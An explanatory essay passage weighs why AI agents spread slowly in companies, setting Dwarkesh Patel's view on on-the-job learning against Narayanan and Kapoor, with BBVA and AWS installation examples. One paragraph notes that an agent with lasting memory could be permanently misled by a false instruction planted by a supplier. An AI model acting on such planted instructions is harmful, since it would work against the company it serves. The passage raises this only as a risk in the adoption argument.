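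### Whether models need to learn on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks the slowness of companies is largely an excuse for what models can't do. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that employees are valuable mainly because they learn by building up context, examining their failures and picking up small improvements as they practise. A model doesn't get better at a job in this way, however often it repeats it.

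Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student plays badly, the teacher sends them away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played. No notes would be good enough to make this work. Patel had spent over 100 hours building small AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as rewriting transcripts. He found the models passable but could not train them as he would an employee. He runs a small business and wanted the tools to work, so bureaucratic caution is unlikely to explain the problem.

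In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), he argues that models which learned as people do would spread very quickly. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and its copies could share whatever they learned. Employers can't be sure how good a job applicant is, but they could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself. Companies hire people all the time despite these disadvantages, so they can evidently absorb new workers into messy workplaces.

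Patel also points out that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, far more than AI companies take in. This is weaker support, because Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect low revenue if the models were good but companies were slow to adopt them.

The comparison with new employees is harder to answer. The outside contractors who worked on METR's code also struggled without context, but a contractor who stayed for a year would overcome most of that disadvantage. Current agents can keep notes, and the notes that Sonnet 4.6 wrote about business software raised its success by a few percentage points, far less than a person gains in a year. Notes work better for facts that someone can state, such as a misleading setting, than for a clerk's sense that an invoice looks wrong.

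One argument for the other view is that an employee brings more than the ability to learn. A new clerk has a contract, a manager and a limit on what they can approve, and the company knows what to do if the clerk steals. An agent that learned perfectly would still need someone to decide which accounts it could change. It would also still read messages from strangers, and because it would remember them, a supplier who planted a false instruction might mislead it permanently. Companies would have reason to introduce such an agent gradually, as they do new staff, but perhaps more slowly, because every copy could repeat a mistake made by one.

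Narayanan and Kapoor could cite BBVA because the bank had capable models for months and got poor results until it changed the design around them. Patel could cite it too, because a worker who could learn would have found out what was wrong and improved without an engineer from the supplier. In both accounts, the bank was missing knowledge. They differ on whether it is reasonable to expect the model to acquire that knowledge itself, and BBVA's figures can't settle this because nobody tried a model that learns.

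### Agents that install agents

If agents could do the engineers' work, much of the dispute would no longer matter in practice. AWS already claims to use agents at every stage of a project and to have cut installation "from months to days". But it schedules five or six engineers to stay with each customer for cycles of about 45 days. CIO Dive (2026) reported that AWS wants agents to keep working in the business afterward, while the customer's engineers learn to run the system themselves.

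AWS's method is partly meant to capture unwritten knowledge. Its software connects to a company's data, adds descriptions of what the data mean and uses AI to produce a knowledge graph, a map of how the company's customers, products and other items are related. Agents consult this map when they work. Amazon presents this as a way to store expertise in the customer's systems instead of in people who may leave. It should work well for anything already in the data, such as which subsidiary belongs to which customer, but a rule that only an employee knows will be missing unless an engineer or an agent asks about it.

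Old software may become less of an obstacle to automation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes a bank employee who reads a balance from a decades-old terminal and types it into a newer web form. Replacing the old system takes years, and connecting such systems one at a time is slow and expensive. An agent that can use both screens can do the task without the bank replacing or connecting the systems, though an agent usually costs more to run through screens than through the command line.

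The evidence on asking questions is less encouraging. In a study by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, coding agents that built customer-service agents asked the client almost nothing. An embedded engineer who asked so little would never have spent a day with the payments team. Training might well correct this habit, though, and asking good questions doesn't require the kind of lasting learning that Patel has in mind.

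Companies would still need to approve changes even if agents became excellent at the rest of the installation. In a hypothetical 12-week installation, connecting systems and writing code might take 6 weeks, and interviews, permissions and changes to people's jobs the other 6. If agents did the technical half ten times as fast, the project would still take 6.6 weeks. To cut the time from months to days, the company would also have to make its decisions faster or leave more of them to the agent.

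The two views therefore predict different things about the engineers. If the main obstacles are missing technical skill and context, suppliers should need fewer people per customer as models improve, and the interviews should be the last part of the work to shrink. If the main obstacle is how fast organisations can change, better models should change what the engineers do without shortening their stay by much, because they would spend the time getting approvals and persuading staff to work differently. AWS will be among the first to see which prediction holds, because it sells projects at a fixed price and in cycles of known length.
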